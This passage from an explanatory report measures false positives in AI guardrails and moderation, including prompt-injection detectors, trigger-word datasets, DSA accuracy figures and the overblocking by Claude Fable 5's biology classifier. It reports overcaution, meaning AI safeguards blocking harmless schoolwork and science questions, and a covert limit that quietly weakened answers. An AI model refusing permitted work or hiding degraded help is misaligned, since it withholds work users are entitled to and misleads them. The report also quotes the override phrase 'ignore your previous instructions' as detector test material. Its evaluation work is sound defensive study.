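Even the smallest domain has about 1,000 safe prompts, so these gaps are far too large to be chance. WildGuard has the most trouble with social media. Llama Guard 2 has the most trouble with law, where it flagged about 92% of safe prompts and 87% of unsafe ones, so it evidently couldn't distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. A topic that is hard for one guard may therefore be easy for another, as with the mathematics prompts that only one of Unit 42's three platforms blocked. Llama Guard 2 may flag so many safe legal prompts because its policy treats financial and legal advice as risky in itself. Some of its errors would then be intended blocks under that policy.

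The way researchers write the safe prompts also matters. For finance, Kang and colleagues asked a language model to invent harmless requests from scratch. For social media, they asked it to make an unsafe post safe with as few changes as possible. The second method produces prompts much closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so WildGuard's higher error rate on social media may partly reflect a harder test. But Llama Guard 2 did better on the closer prompts, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

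Scores also vary by risk category within a single domain. On prompts modelled on Instagram's policies, the average F1 across all guards was 71.5% for hate speech and 27.3% for identity misrepresentation. The Instagram set has 17,064 prompts in 23 categories, or about 740 per category, so a gap this large is not just sampling noise. F1 combines misses with wrong blocks, but misses probably dominate here, because across social media the guards averaged 70.1% precision and only 47.9% recall. The low F1 alone is therefore no reason to loosen the rules on identity misrepresentation.

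### Trigger words

Many injection attacks contain a phrase like "ignore your previous instructions". A detector that learns from such attacks can come to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack, and then flag a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, made a dataset called NotInject to measure this. They built it in four steps:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injection attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks.
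2. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words that weren't typical of attacks, which left 113 trigger words.
3. The language model wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.
4. The model and then human reviewers checked that the prompts were harmless.

All 339 prompts are benign, so every flag is a false positive. In 2024, Li and Liu tested four open-source injection detectors, and each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the prompts. The commercial Lakera Guard and the general safety model Llama Guard 3 had far fewer false positives but were worse at detecting attacks.

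In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published new results on the same prompts for eight guard models. The table shows the number of false positives among the 113 prompts in each group:

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
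| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granite Guardian's blended rate of 5.9% conceals a sixfold rise from one trigger word to three, which is unlikely to be chance. The other guards' counts are too small to conclude much from individually, although none of them falls as trigger words are added. LLaDA-Guard has one of the two perfect scores, but Lek and colleagues built it themselves, so independent tests would be welcome.

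These low numbers don't show that injection detectors have improved since 2024, because Lek and colleagues tested general safety guards, and only Llama Guard 3 appears in both studies. Shire and Kim's results suggest that specialised detectors still have the problem. Two ready-made injection detectors wrongly flagged 21.6% and 80.4% of all 1,472 benign-adjacent prompts in their study. Two broader guards flagged 15.2% and 18.0% but caught fewer than half of the actual injections.

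Trigger words aren't specific to injection, since identity terms can have the same effect in content moderation.

### Reading a detector's word weights

With a simple enough detector, a tester can see directly which words push a prompt towards a flag. Shire and Kim's word-based detector gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. It adds up the weights of those in the prompt and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is an attack:

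*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)))

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of term *j*, *x*ⱼ measures how prominent the term is in the prompt, and *b* is a constant. A positive weight raises the probability whenever the term appears, regardless of what the person means by it.

Some of the highest weights belong to everyday words such as "and" and "you". Security words, including "disregard", "instructions", "system", "internal" and "hidden", rank below them with weights between 4.06 and 5.88. Real users also need these words for harmless requests. Among the 872 harmless prompts from public collections, 198 (22.7%) contain terms for overriding instructions, and 342 (39.2%) contain terms for systems, tools or context. One person asked for help writing a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that resists hijacking, and the detector treated the request as an attack,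 with a probability of 0.85.

Testers can't read the weights of a neural detector in this way, so Shire and Kim checked whether their DeBERTa detector reacted to phrases that sound like instructions, such as "act as" or "imagine you are". It wrongly flagged 59.1% of the harmless prompts with such phrases and 24.7% of those without. The collection each prompt came from might explain some of this gap, since the detector flagged 37.0% of the prompts from one collection but 4.7% of those from another. Shire and Kim therefore repeated the comparison within part of a single collection, where the rates were 62.7% and 38.3%, so the phrasing still made a difference of 24 points.

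### Categories chosen in advance and categories found in the failures

A tester can define categories before the test or look for them among the failures afterwards. Shire and Kim chose prompts from public collections by subject, regardless of whether any detector had flagged them, so the resulting rate is a fair measure for that subject. But defining categories beforehand misses any the tester hasn't thought of. Campbell and colleagues' list of security words covered only about an eighth of the refusals.

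Campbell and colleagues converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked at its ten nearest neighbours. Among the neighbours of refused requests, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% among the neighbours of other requests. Refusals therefore cluster by meaning, and reading a cluster may reveal a category that no list contained. The embeddings also predicted refusals much better than the keywords and claims of authorisation did, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.57 (0.5 is no better than chance).

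Li and Liu searched for trigger words more directly, by running their detector on each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so every token flagged was one that the detector had learned to associate with attacks.

Calculating the error rate for a category found in this way requires counting the passes as well as the failures. Suppose 8 of the 20 harmless prompts that the homework assistant's guardrail wrongly blocked contain the word "acid". The error rate for that word is 80% if the guardrail allowed only 2 other harmless prompts containing it, but 2% if it allowed 392.

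The developers also need new prompts to confirm the finding. A category drawn around known failures is certain to look bad on those failures, and a team that tries enough categories will find a bad one by chance. The new prompts should come from real users where possible, because retesting only on prompts written for the purpose can make a problem look solved when it isn't. In one experiment, Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks to their DeBERTa detector's training data. The false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from the public collections.

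### Matched prompt pairs

Topic and wording usually go together, because people who write "exploit" are mostly asking about exploits. To separate the two, a tester can change one and keep the other the same:

| | Neutral word | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | How do I stop a background process? | How do I kill a background process? |
| Gardening | How do I get rid of the weeds in my lawn? | How do I kill the weeds in my lawn? |

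If the guardrail blocks only the two prompts containing "kill", the word is the likely cause. If it blocks only the two computing prompts, the topic is the likely cause. If it blocks only the question about killing a process, the cause is the combination of word and topic, which would not be clear from a chart by topic or a chart by word.

One set of four proves little, so the tester needs many. Imagine 200 pairs of harmless prompts that differ only in one word:

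| | Trigger version allowed | Trigger version blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version allowed | 150 | 27 |
| Neutral version blocked | 3 | 20 |

The guardrail blocked 47 prompts with the trigger word and 23 without it, so the word raises the false positive rate from 11.5% to 23.5%. The verdicts differed in 30 pairs. In 27 of these, the guardrail blocked only the version with the word, and in 3 it blocked only the version without it. If the word made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. In the 20 pairs where the guardrail blocked both versions, something other than the word was enough to cause the block. The next step for those pairs is to keep the wording and change the topic.

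Without such pairs, an evaluator can easily mistake the effect of a topic for the effect of a word. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without security words as semantically equivalent, but the published rates are consistent with a comparison of all requests that had such a word against all those that didn't. The requests with "exploit" or "payload" may have been about more sensitive tasks.

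Campbell and colleagues came closer to a matched test with claims of authorisation. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students made such a claim, for example by saying they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%, or by about 11 refusals. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because a model can refuse a request once and accept it the next time. A tester could measure this by also resending the refused requests unchanged. The study's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both a security word and a claim of authorisation, appears to rest on only about ten requests.

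Lek and colleagues tested guards that check a model's responses. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, so any change in the verdict had to come from the prompt. The unsafe prompt raised the share of responses flagged by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 20.8 for Llama Guard 3. The difference was almost zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. Sorting these errors by the content of the response would not reveal that the prompt caused them.

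A prompt's format can matter as much as its vocabulary. Shire and Kim took 333 of their benign-adjacent prompts and altered each in three ways: they put it inside JSON, a data format, surrounded it with other text, or added an official-sounding opening. The DeBERTa detector flagged 81% of the altered prompts, compared with 38% of the full benign-adjacent set.

Rewording can also change what a prompt means. An official-sounding opening, for instance, might make a harmless question really resemble an attack. Someone who hasn't seen the guardrail's verdicts should read both versions of each pair and discard any pair that no longer mean the same thing.

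## Uneven errors in content moderation

The name of a group of people can set off a classifier that screens comments for abuse, just as the word "ignore" can set off an injection detector. Researchers worked out how to measure this kind of error years before chatbots had guardrails. Large platforms in the European Union now have to publish error rates for their automated moderation, but few of these figures show where the errors occur.

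### Comments that name a group

In 2018, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, showed that imbalances in training data can make a classifier for toxic (abusive) comments do better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. They called this unintended bias. They used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled for toxicity. If most of the training comments containing "gay" are insults, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse and flag a comment such as "I am a gay man".

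A standard test can miss the problem because its comments usually come from the same source as the training data and have the same imbalance. If nearly all the test comments containing "gay" are insults, a classifier that flags every comment with that word will look accurate. Dixon and colleagues therefore also used a synthetic test set, which lets a tester swap one identity term for another and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, as with matched prompt pairs.

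*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes three measures for real comments. All three use AUC (another name for AUROC), which here is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. For each identity term, the tester splits the comments into a subgroup, which mentions the term, and a background, which is everything else. The measures differ in where the two comments come from:

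| Measure | Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier can't tell toxic from harmless among comments that mention the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless comments that mention the group score too high, which leads to false positives |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments that mention the group score too low, which leads to false negatives |

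Here are invented scores for twelve comments, half of which contain the word "gay":

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Contain "gay" | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

The subgroup AUC is 1 because every toxic comment containing "gay" scores higher than every harmless one containing it. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the toxic background comment scores higher in only six of the nine pairings with a harmless "gay" comment, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags all three harmless comments that contain the word and none of the other harmless comments. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would avoid these false positives but miss all three toxic background comments.

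This would barely lower the overall AUC. If only 1% of comments contained the word and the scores followed the same pattern, the overall AUC would be about 0.997. In each of the three measures, every comparison includes at least one comment from the subgroup, so the other comments can't mask the errors.

Averaging over many identity terms can hide uneven errors again. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) uses the three measures to test a method of reducing bias and averages each measure across terms.

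### HateCheck

The AUC measures can show which group the errors affect, but not what kind of sentence the classifier misunderstands. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, sort test cases by the ability that each one requires. Their suite has 29 functional tests, which they based on earlier research and on interviews with civil society groups. Several of the tests contrast hateful sentences with harmless ones that use similar words, as in these invented examples:

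| Ability tested | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs | Someone shouts a slur at a neighbour | A member of the group uses the same word with pride (a reclaimed slur) |
| Negation | "Immigrants are not welcome here" | "Immigrants are not a threat" |
| Counter-speech | "Immigrants are parasites" | "Anyone who calls immigrants parasites should be ashamed" |
| Profanity | "Damn immigrants, I hate them all" | "Damn, I hate Mondays" |

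A classifier that only looks for certain words might get the whole middle column right and the whole right-hand column wrong. On a real platform, a classifier that failed every case of counter-speech that quotes hate would silence people for objecting to abuse. If each of the 29 tests had the same number of cases and the classifier got everything else right, it would still score 96.6%.

Röttger and colleagues tested two popular commercial models and models close to the best available at the time, and found critical weaknesses. The failure rates, like those from other purpose-written stress tests, don't predict how often these errors occur in real comments.

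*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, and slurs that also have an innocent meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A comparison between languages may therefore omit a category that matters in English, and other languages may have categories that aren't on an English list.

Many moderation systems now use large language models, which may handle negation and quotation better than older classifiers did. But their errors can still be very uneven, as WildGuard's were between social media and finance.

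### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online services to publish regular reports on their content moderation. Under Article 15, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states.

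The law doesn't define "accuracy". TikTok (2025) announced in August that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of the year. For the second half, it reported 91.8%. This is about a tenfold rise in the error rate, probably because TikTok changed how it calculated the figure after new reporting rules took effect in July.

Those rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets common templates. Platforms now have to report accuracy, precision and recall, both overall and for each of the 24 official languages. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports from eight platforms, covering July to December 2025.

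Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues say in one passage that LinkedIn covered 22 languages, but in another that it reported by country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it used countries as a substitute. This works poorly for a country like Belgium, where one figure covers posts in Dutch, French and German. If a detector worked badly in German, the Belgian figure might barely change, because few Belgians speak German as their first language.

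### Why the platforms' accuracy figures aren't comparable

These are the overall figures that the platforms reported. The last column is a calculation from them, explained below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of prohibited content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
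| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 10% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63% to 86% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed almost half of the prohibited content. If 5,000 of a million posts were prohibited, systems with the precision and recall that Facebook reported would catch 2,600 of them, miss 2,400 and wrongly flag about 108 harmless posts. That makes about 2,500 errors, or an accuracy of 99.75%, only slightly above the 99.5% of a system that flagged nothing.

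The same reasoning works backwards. If accuracy *a*, precision *q* and recall *r* all describe the same set of cases, the prohibited share of that set must be

*p* = (1 − *a*) / (1 + *r*/*q* − 2*r*)

By this calculation, at most about 1% of Facebook's cases were prohibited, compared with about 96% of TikTok's. TikTok may have measured accuracy mainly on content that its systems or users had already flagged, while Facebook seems to have included many ordinary posts. TikTok's 91.8% therefore isn't evidence that its moderation is less accurate than Facebook's.

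Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of cases. For every 100 prohibited items, a recall of 95% means 5 misses, and a precision of 94% means about 6 wrong flags. Even if the set contained nothing else, that would be 11 errors in 106 items, so accuracy should be at least about 90%, but Snapchat reported 84%. The overall figures may be averages over countries or detectors. If so, the other platforms' figures could be averages too, and the implied shares would be only rough guides.

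YouTube reported user content and advertisements separately, which Trujillo and colleagues count as a formatting problem. But a combined figure would have hidden a huge difference in recall, which was 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements. The lower figure is hard to believe. YouTube reported about 30 million moderation actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If automated systems took most of those actions and caught only 0.15% of what they should have, they missed more than ten billion prohibited items. The 0.15% figure is more likely a mistake or a measure of something unusual.

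Even the number of moderation decisions is uncertain. Besides publishing periodic reports, platforms must send a record of each decision to a public EU database. YouTube's report has about 176 times as many own-initiative actions on user content as the database does, and LinkedIn's has about 27 times as many. The two sources also differ on which decisions were automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database records as fully automated. Given these discrepancies, the European Commission seems optimistic in saying that the new format makes it easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms.

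### Meta's estimate of one or two in ten

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would change its moderation to make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate behind that decision. In December 2024, the company removed millions of pieces of content every day, and "one to two out of every 10 of those actions may have been mistakes". The estimate excludes large-scale spam attacks.

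The estimate is a share of removals, not of all posts, so it means that precision was between 80% and 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision as above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, with less than 0.1% of all content wrongly removed. But Meta counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content per quarter, and wrongly removing 0.01% of 200 billion would mean 20 million mistakes.

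Meta measures precision by having reviewers relabel a sample of removed content, according to its *Precision* (2025). A removal counts as an error if the reviewers judge that the content complied with Meta's policies, rather than with users' own standards. The measure covers most enforcement, including decisions by both automated systems and human reviewers. That may be why Facebook's worldwide precision is lower than the 96% in its EU report, which concerns automated systems.

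By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are higher than the December 2024 estimate, but the two may not cover the same removals. The earlier estimate excluded spam attacks, while Meta uses spam as an example when describing the newer measures. If spam removals are correct more often than other removals, including them would raise precision even if the other removals were no more accurate than before.

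Meta also says it halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many errors while it worked on them, and raised the thresholds of others. This is the same approach as attributing guardrail errors to individual detectors. However, the claim is about the number of mistakes, and Meta also removed less content in a range of policy areas. Removing half as much content with the same precision would also halve the number of wrongful removals.

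The share of prohibited content on Meta's platforms stayed about level for most policy areas, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

### The missing breakdown by policy area

Meta calculates precision by policy area, but the headline figures cover each platform as a whole. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains why the company needs the breakdown to estimate how many posts it wrongly removes. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so the overall precision mostly reflects spam.

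With invented precision rates, the difference looks like this:

| | Removals | Precision | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 300 million | 98% | 6 million |
| Violence and incitement | 8 million | 75% | 2 million |
| Both | 308 million | 97.4% | 8 million |

Applying the overall 97.4% to violence and incitement would give an estimate of about 208,000 wrongful removals, roughly a tenth of the real number. Meta avoids this error by measuring each area separately and adding up the results. But when an area has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next larger group, so the smallest areas are the most likely to get a blended rate.

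The policy-area data available to outsiders is different. The hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how common violations are, how much content Meta acted on, how much of it Meta found before users reported it, and how many decisions users appealed. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for accuracy data comparable across languages or regions. Meta initially offered to share accuracy data with the Board confidentially instead of publishing it.

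Quarterly totals can also hide errors concentrated in a short time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled false positives.

### Why appeals give a biased picture

When a platform doesn't publish precision by category, successful appeals are only a rough substitute. A successful appeal usually means that the platform made a mistake, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. But this number can rise either because platforms make more mistakes or because they make appealing easier.

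The main difficulty is that only some users appeal. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the tendency to appeal varies considerably between people and between groups. If it also varies by category, a comparison of reversals can be badly wrong. In an invented example, a platform has 90% precision in each of two policy areas, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Photographers who depend on their accounts often appeal when the platform removes a picture for nudity, but people whose posts it removes as drug sales mostly don't appeal, because they prefer not to draw attention to themselves.

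| | Nudity | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 600 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 450 | 450 |
| Posts restored | 600 | 100 |
| Restored, as a share of removals | 6% | 1% |
| Restored, as a share of appeals | 57% | 18% |

The platform makes the same number of mistakes in both areas, but nudity looks six times worse by one measure and three times worse by the other. Davy gives no appeal rates by category, so the gap on real platforms could be smaller or larger than this one.

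If reviewers decide appeals correctly, the number of restored posts is a lower limit on the number of wrongful removals. This limit is only approximate on Meta's platforms, because Meta also restores posts when circumstances change or when it finds an error itself, and it doesn't allow appeals where there are extreme safety concerns. Appeals against removals also provide no information about prohibited posts that the platform missed.

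Following a single category over time avoids comparing different kinds of users, but the choice of denominator still matters. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Davy found that the number of appeals stayed level while the number of successful ones more than doubled, and concludes that unjustified actions probably rose at least somewhat. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore more than doubled, but the share of actions that Meta reversed may have changed little, because the number of actions had also roughly doubled. Precision could have stayed about the same while many more people lost posts unfairly.

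Davy cites a 2019 report that Meta commissioned from independent experts, who recommended publishing reversal rates but not as the only measure of accuracy. Reversal rates depend on who complains. Having reviewers relabel a random sample of removals from each policy area and language avoids this bias. To estimate misses as well, the platform has to sample the posts it left up. Prohibited posts are so rare among these that a random sample has to be very large, particularly for a small language.

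## A worked case: the safety classifiers of Claude Fable 5

Outsiders can partly sort Claude Fable 5's classifier failures by category, though they can't sort Meta's wrongful removals by policy area. Anthropic tells users when a classifier has fired and usually which kind, and independent testers have published results by subject.

### The system at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to approved organisations. Fable 5 had separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that these fallbacks happened in less than 5% of sessions.

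The biology classifier was by far the bluntest of these. Classifiers on earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups might want help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and they beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

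Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It knew this would frustrate people with harmless questions, but later wrote that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The session figure doesn't show the effect of this decision. An accountant could have used Fable 5 for a month without a fallback, while a biology student might have had one in almost every session.

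Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that limited its help with developing advanced language models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". In a statement that Willison (2026), a software developer, posted on his blog on 11 June, Anthropic called the hidden design "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It said it had hidden the safeguard because that allowed narrower targeting, with very few false positives. Users had no way to check that. Someone affected by a hidden limit gets a weaker answer without notice, so nobody can attribute the failure to a detector. The 5% figure counts visible fallbacks, so it presumably left these cases out.

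### Benchmark scores with and without refusals

Through the API, the interface that developers use, a flagged request gets no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback. Evaluators therefore had to decide how to score refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports both sets of scores from Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks:

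| | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |

The classifiers barely lowered Fable 5's score on the index, but they moved it from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. If the index contains few questions on the blocked subjects, failures on those questions can barely change the overall score, just as a problem in Welsh barely changes the homework assistant's total.

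If the two GPQA scores come from the same run, they also show that Fable 5 refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. It refused at least 37.6% because the 37.62-point difference consists of questions that it refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. It refused at most 44.4% because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. GPQA also covers physics, which probably explains why Fable 5 refused fewer than half of its questions.

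Other evaluators reported scores that blended the two models. Artificial Analysis, which publishes an index of ten tests, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Fable 5's first-place score of 64.9 includes Opus 4.8's answers on those tasks.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported separate pass rates for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone (22.8%) and those where Opus 4.8 took over (17.6%). The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that Opus 4.8 took over on about 15% of the tasks. According to the article, however, Fable 5 refused about 35%. With that share, the overall pass rate would be 21.0%. The 35% may count something else, such as tasks with any flag, or one of the figures may be wrong.

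Anthropic's tables mix two ways of scoring tasks where a safeguard intervenes. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September 2026, reports that the score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1. But Fable 5 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened, while an Opus model finished such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change in scoring.

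Comparing the same model with stricter and looser safeguards is a better way to measure how much they reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, which has the stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. The stricter safeguards seem to have lowered the score by about five points, even though Opus models finished the flagged tasks.

### A probe of 120 exam questions

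An unsigned and unreviewed test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, sorted blocks by school subject. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU and sent each question separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with an instruction to reply only with the letter of the answer. A script recorded whether Fable 5 answered or returned a policy error. The tester put the same questions to Opus 4.8 as a control.

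| Subject | Tester's reason for including it | Questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | Plainly benign | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | Plainly benign | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | Plainly benign | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Close to a blocked subject | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Close to a blocked subject | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | Close to a blocked subject | 8 of 15 |
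| Virology | Blocks expected | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | Blocks expected | 0 of 15 |
| All subjects | | 43 of 120 (36%) |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5 blocked some of them, including one about natural selection among giraffes and another about how many phases a three-component mixture can have at equilibrium.

The 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose. Testing only mathematics, philosophy and econometrics would have given 0%, and testing only the four biology, chemistry and medicine subjects would have given 72%. A school that knew the rate for each subject could have kept Fable 5 for mathematics lessons and used another model for biology.

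The tester was surprised that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, and concluded that the classifier couldn't distinguish teaching material from research. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic meant to block almost all biology at launch. Most of these blocks were therefore intended, although a student would call them errors. The gap between 15 and 11 blocked questions is also weak evidence with samples this small.

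The computer security result and Vals AI's refusal rate of nearly 100% on cybersecurity questions may both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Exam questions are mostly about what a term means or how a protocol works, whereas Anthropic designed its cyber classifiers to stop exploitation and other offensive tasks. If Vals AI's questions involved such tasks, "cybersecurity" was too broad a bucket, and a tester who used only exam questions would have found no problem with the cyber classifier.

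The first 15 questions in a file are not a random sample, and each question got only one attempt. Multiple-choice questions may also set off the classifiers more or less often than ordinary conversation does. The error message didn't name a category, so the tester could sort the blocks by subject but not by classifier. All the questions were harmless, so the test didn't measure how often the classifiers fail to block harmful ones. The tester also warned that Anthropic could change the classifiers without changing the model.

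### The August revision of the biology classifier

Anthropic announced such a change on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution (the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content) to describe harmless uses in detail. It had also asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, but to the newer Opus 5. The change was overdue for many users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, calls the overblocking "a running joke" and mentions sessions that stopped in the middle of a task.

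If the new classifier still catches every request that the launch classifier was right to block, then the 85% of blocks that disappeared were all wrong, and the launch classifier's precision was at most 15%. If the launch classifier's precision was higher than that, the new classifier must be letting some prohibited requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (research that could help or harm), but it doesn't give a miss rate.

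A footnote to the announcement gives the expected fall in all fallbacks, whichever classifier caused them, for each of Anthropic's products. These figures make it possible to estimate how much of the problem biology had been. If biology caused a share *s* of a product's fallbacks, and 85% of those disappeared while everything else stayed the same, the total fell by 0.85*s*. Dividing the total fall by 0.85 therefore gives *s*:

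| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Biology's implied share before | Biology's implied share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai (chat) | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork (office tasks) | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| API | 7% | 8% | 1% |

The biology classifier probably caused about four in five fallbacks on Claude.ai, and the revision removed two thirds of all fallbacks there. Developers using the API would hardly have noticed the revision, because other classifiers caused more than nine tenths of their fallbacks.

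The calculation assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product and that other fallbacks didn't change. The first assumption is doubtful because the 85% is an average over products, and people who use the API for biology may be more likely to do the kind of research that Anthropic still blocks. If biology fallbacks on the API fell by only 50%, biology's share there would have been 14%, not 8%. The contrast between chat and coding is more secure. Biology must have caused at least 67% of fallbacks on Claude.ai, even if the revision eliminated every biology fallback there. Biology's share on Claude Code could have been that high only if biology fallbacks there fell by just 25% or so.

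Later descriptions apply the 85% figure to different sets of requests. In August, it referred to the drop in all biology-related fallbacks. In the Fable 5.1 announcement, it referred to how much less often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported it as 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions". If blocks on elementary questions fell by 85% and blocks on research stayed level, total biology fallbacks fell by less than 85%. A virologist who read only the Axios version might expect far fewer interruptions and then see almost no difference.

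### Cybersecurity blocks and a changed policy

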